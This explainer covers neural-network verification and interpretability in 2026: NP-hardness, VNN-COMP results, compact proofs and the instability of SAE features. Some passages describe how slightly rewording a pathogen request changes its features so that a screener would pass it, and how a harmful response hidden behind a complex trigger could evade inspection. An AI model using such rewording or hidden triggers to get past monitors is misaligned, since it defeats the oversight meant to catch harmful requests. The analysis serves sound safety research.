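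We can link verification to other problems by building logic puzzles into networks. The 3-SAT puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) gives 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. We can add one such unit for each condition, and other units that detect inputs other than 0 and 1. All these units can be zero at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to decide whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution.

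NP-completeness describes the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues found that their method could often ignore many of the units. No one has proved that a fast method for all networks is impossible. It would be impossible if P, the class of problems with fast solutions, were different from NP, but no one knows whether it is. The theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026) listed the P versus NP question among the problems AI had not solved.

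Stronger claims about the difficulty of verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, and an internal Claude model found another, which appears in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Froese and colleagues had shown that, if the hypothesis were true, going through the n^(hd) cases would be essentially the best possible general method. That conclusion has lost its support but could still be true, since, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The NP-completeness result still stands because it did not depend on the hypothesis.

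The refutation does not make verifiers any faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow's October post adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for several other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

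### What verification tools can prove in 2026

Modern verifiers avoid checking most of the cases by calculating bounds. In the two-unit network, with inputs from −1 to 1, each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 1. This simple interval method ignores that both units depend on the same x, so it cannot rule out an output of 1 for an input of −1, a difference of 2.

The CROWN method keeps track of the input by enclosing each unit's value between two straight lines. With the best choice of lines, it proves that the output is between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5. The margin of 0.5 is still larger than 0.1, so the verifier splits the inputs at zero and computes the bounds again for each side. On each side, one unit is on and the other is off, so the bounds become exact and the proof is complete. This splitting technique, called branch and bound, lets verifiers settle any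 such question given enough time. Without it, they may return "unknown".

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on a common set of problems. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks and properties included:

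| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Rephrasing a sentence does not change its class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to pixels do not change the label |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The same |
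| VGGNet-16, an ImageNet network | 138 million | 150,528 | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Katz and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that the aircraft networks' advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course, which is the kind of guarantee a safety engineer wants.

The people who proposed the problems chose them to suit the competition, so the winner's 94 per cent doesn't measure the share of all reasonable questions that verifiers can answer. Some of them removed problems that simple methods could solve, and all set time limits. An earlier experiment by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the entrants, gives a better idea of the difficulty. He trained six image networks with a method that makes them easier to verify, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With up to 1,000 seconds per image,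 it left 5 per cent of the 60,000 questions unanswered. One network classified 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0 per cent that the answer would stay correct after small changes to the pixels.

Parameter count only partly determines how hard a property is to prove. Some of the competition's networks have tens of millions of parameters but very few inputs, and a property that lets one pixel vary is much easier to prove than one that lets them all vary. Attention also makes verification harder. For that reason, the networks in the vision-transformer problems have only two or three layers, with three attention heads. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary image networks reach 85 per cent or more.

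Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs the network rounds its sums, so a property that a verifier proves by a tiny margin may fail on the chip. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

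The sentence classifier was the competition's only language benchmark, and it shows how far these methods are from verifying chatbots. A separate, much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark shortens to 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the small network that uses those numbers to sort the sentence into one of two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Marin 535B-A23B has over 100 million times as many parameters as this classifier, and about 3,900 times as many as VGGNet-16.

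### Properties that are hard to write as a formula

Even an unlimited verifier can only check a property that someone has stated. An aircraft controller's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and the property is a comparison between its outputs. For an image, "slightly changed" can mean that no pixel moves by more than 1/255 of its range.

Text has no such natural measure of a small change. Replacing "culture" with a listed synonym may preserve the meaning of a sentence about music but change the meaning of one about bacteria. The sentence-classifier benchmark therefore generates rephrasings of a sentence, turns them into points, and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The proof covers every point in the box, but some points may not correspond to any sentence, and a rephrasing that was not generated may fall outside the box. The survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness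 of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) concludes that researchers do not yet have a complete mathematical definition of robustness for text.

Honesty is even harder to express as a formula. A formula for "the model never asserts a falsehood" would have to identify assertions in any wording and determine which are false. If honesty instead means that the model asserts only what it believes, the formula would also have to specify which internal numbers count as a belief. Proving a simpler property can be useless, even if the proof is valid. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would provably never assert a falsehood about the world, but nobody would want to use it.

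Some narrower properties are easy to state, such as that a model never produces a particular password. According to the survey's forecast, verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, because the methods have been scaling up. Verification would still help only with properties that someone can write down.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

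Another approach is to work out how a network computes its answers, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability, and use that knowledge in the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on the toy task of finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models, each with a different seed. Each copy had about 8,300 parameters and a single attention head. On average, the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

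Gross and colleagues studied one copy closely and found a simple mechanism. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. They measured the other 150 copies and found the same mechanism, so different seeds had led to much the same solution.

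They then proved lower limits on each copy's accuracy, using different amounts of this knowledge:

| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into parts, and that order hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | More of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the input 50, 20, 30, 40, for example, it checks sequences made from 50, 40 and 20, and from 50, 40 and 30. If 50 scores highest by a sufficient margin in all of these, it must also score highest when 20 and 30 appear together. Understanding the network made this proof about four million times shorter.

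The guaranteed accuracy falls because the explanation is incomplete. The parameters also contain small irregularities that follow no pattern the researchers could find, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 irregularities can each shift the output by up to 0.01. If they vary independently around zero, their combined effect will typically be 0.1 or less, but the proof has to allow for 1. In one of the shorter proofs, treating the irregularities crudely reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.0003 per cent.

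Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes the method as a way to grade explanations. An explanation of a network can be judged by how short a proof it makes possible and how much that proof guarantees.

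### What interpretability recovers from language models

In a large language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. To address this, researchers usually train a second network to imitate one part of the model, using many more units but allowing only a few to be active at once. These units, called features, are easier to label. One might respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The two main types of second network are sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the numbers passing between layers, and transcoders, which reproduce a layer's calculation. Researchers can then list the active features for a prompt to get a rough description of what the model is processing.

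Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that such descriptions apply to the substitute network and may not be true of the model. They tested published substitutes for five open models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters. For each sentence, they listed the 20 most active features, reworded the sentence and counted how many of those features stayed in the top 20. Averaged over layers, about 11 to 18 stayed when they replaced one word with a synonym, and about 5 to 14 when another language model rephrased the whole sentence, depending on the model and type of substitute.

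In one example, the features for a request indicated that it was about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they indicated that it was about workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by reading the features would have blocked the original and allowed the reworded version.

Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, the smallest of the five, predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes, so even a perfect description of it would have changed. But Ladner and Althoff also measured the substitutes' error directly, and in GPT-2 it grew so much in later layers that they doubt the features there mean much. Retraining one substitute cut the largest error they could not rule out by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its top 20 features that the feature would remain under every rewording in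 the set they considered.

These measurements cannot be combined into a percentage of the model that remains unexplained. A substitute may copy a layer closely on ordinary text but fail on a rare prompt, and even an accurate copy explains little if its labels are misleading. Researchers can avoid substitutes by tracing calculations in the model itself, but Ladner and Althoff note that such methods do not yet scale to frontier models.

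Proofs about the internal workings of language models cover even less. Ladner and Althoff had to examine each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved facts about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In the second layer, its method settled 47.9 per cent of one group of questions when the numbers representing the input could change by up to 0.001, compared with 0.2 per cent for CROWN.

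### Whether inspection is only a matter of effort

A developer can read every parameter of a network, change any of them and rerun it on any input, which no biologist can do with a brain. It may therefore seem that checking a model only takes enough work, and AI can now do more of that work. Two people at Stony Brook University created the verifier Vibecheck over two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. The theory of computation does not rule out much better tools, and Gross and colleagues' four-million-fold reduction shows how much the right insight can help.

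But someone can know the value of every parameter in a network, and even what each one is for, without knowing what the network will do. The competition included 100 networks with 3-SAT puzzles built into them, the largest with about 35,000 parameters. An engineer could learn which condition every unit represents and still have to solve the puzzle to find out whether any input produces a particular output. A harmful response that depends on a complicated trigger could be just as hard to find in a language model.

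Those networks are hard because someone designed them that way, and trained networks may be more regular. Simplicity bias gives some reason to hope so, and all 151 of Gross and colleagues' networks learned the same mechanism. But a simple function can have a messy implementation. Leftover irregularities weakened the proofs even for a network with 8,300 parameters and a mechanism that takes two sentences to describe. More effort is unlikely to be enough for large language models without better explanations of their mechanisms and precise statements of what to prove.

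Inspection can be useful even when it falls short of proof, because one confirmed fault may be reason enough not to release a model. Failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence for releasing it. In Ladner and Althoff's example, the pathogen features were a good reason to block the original request, but the absence of those features did not justify allowing the reworded one.
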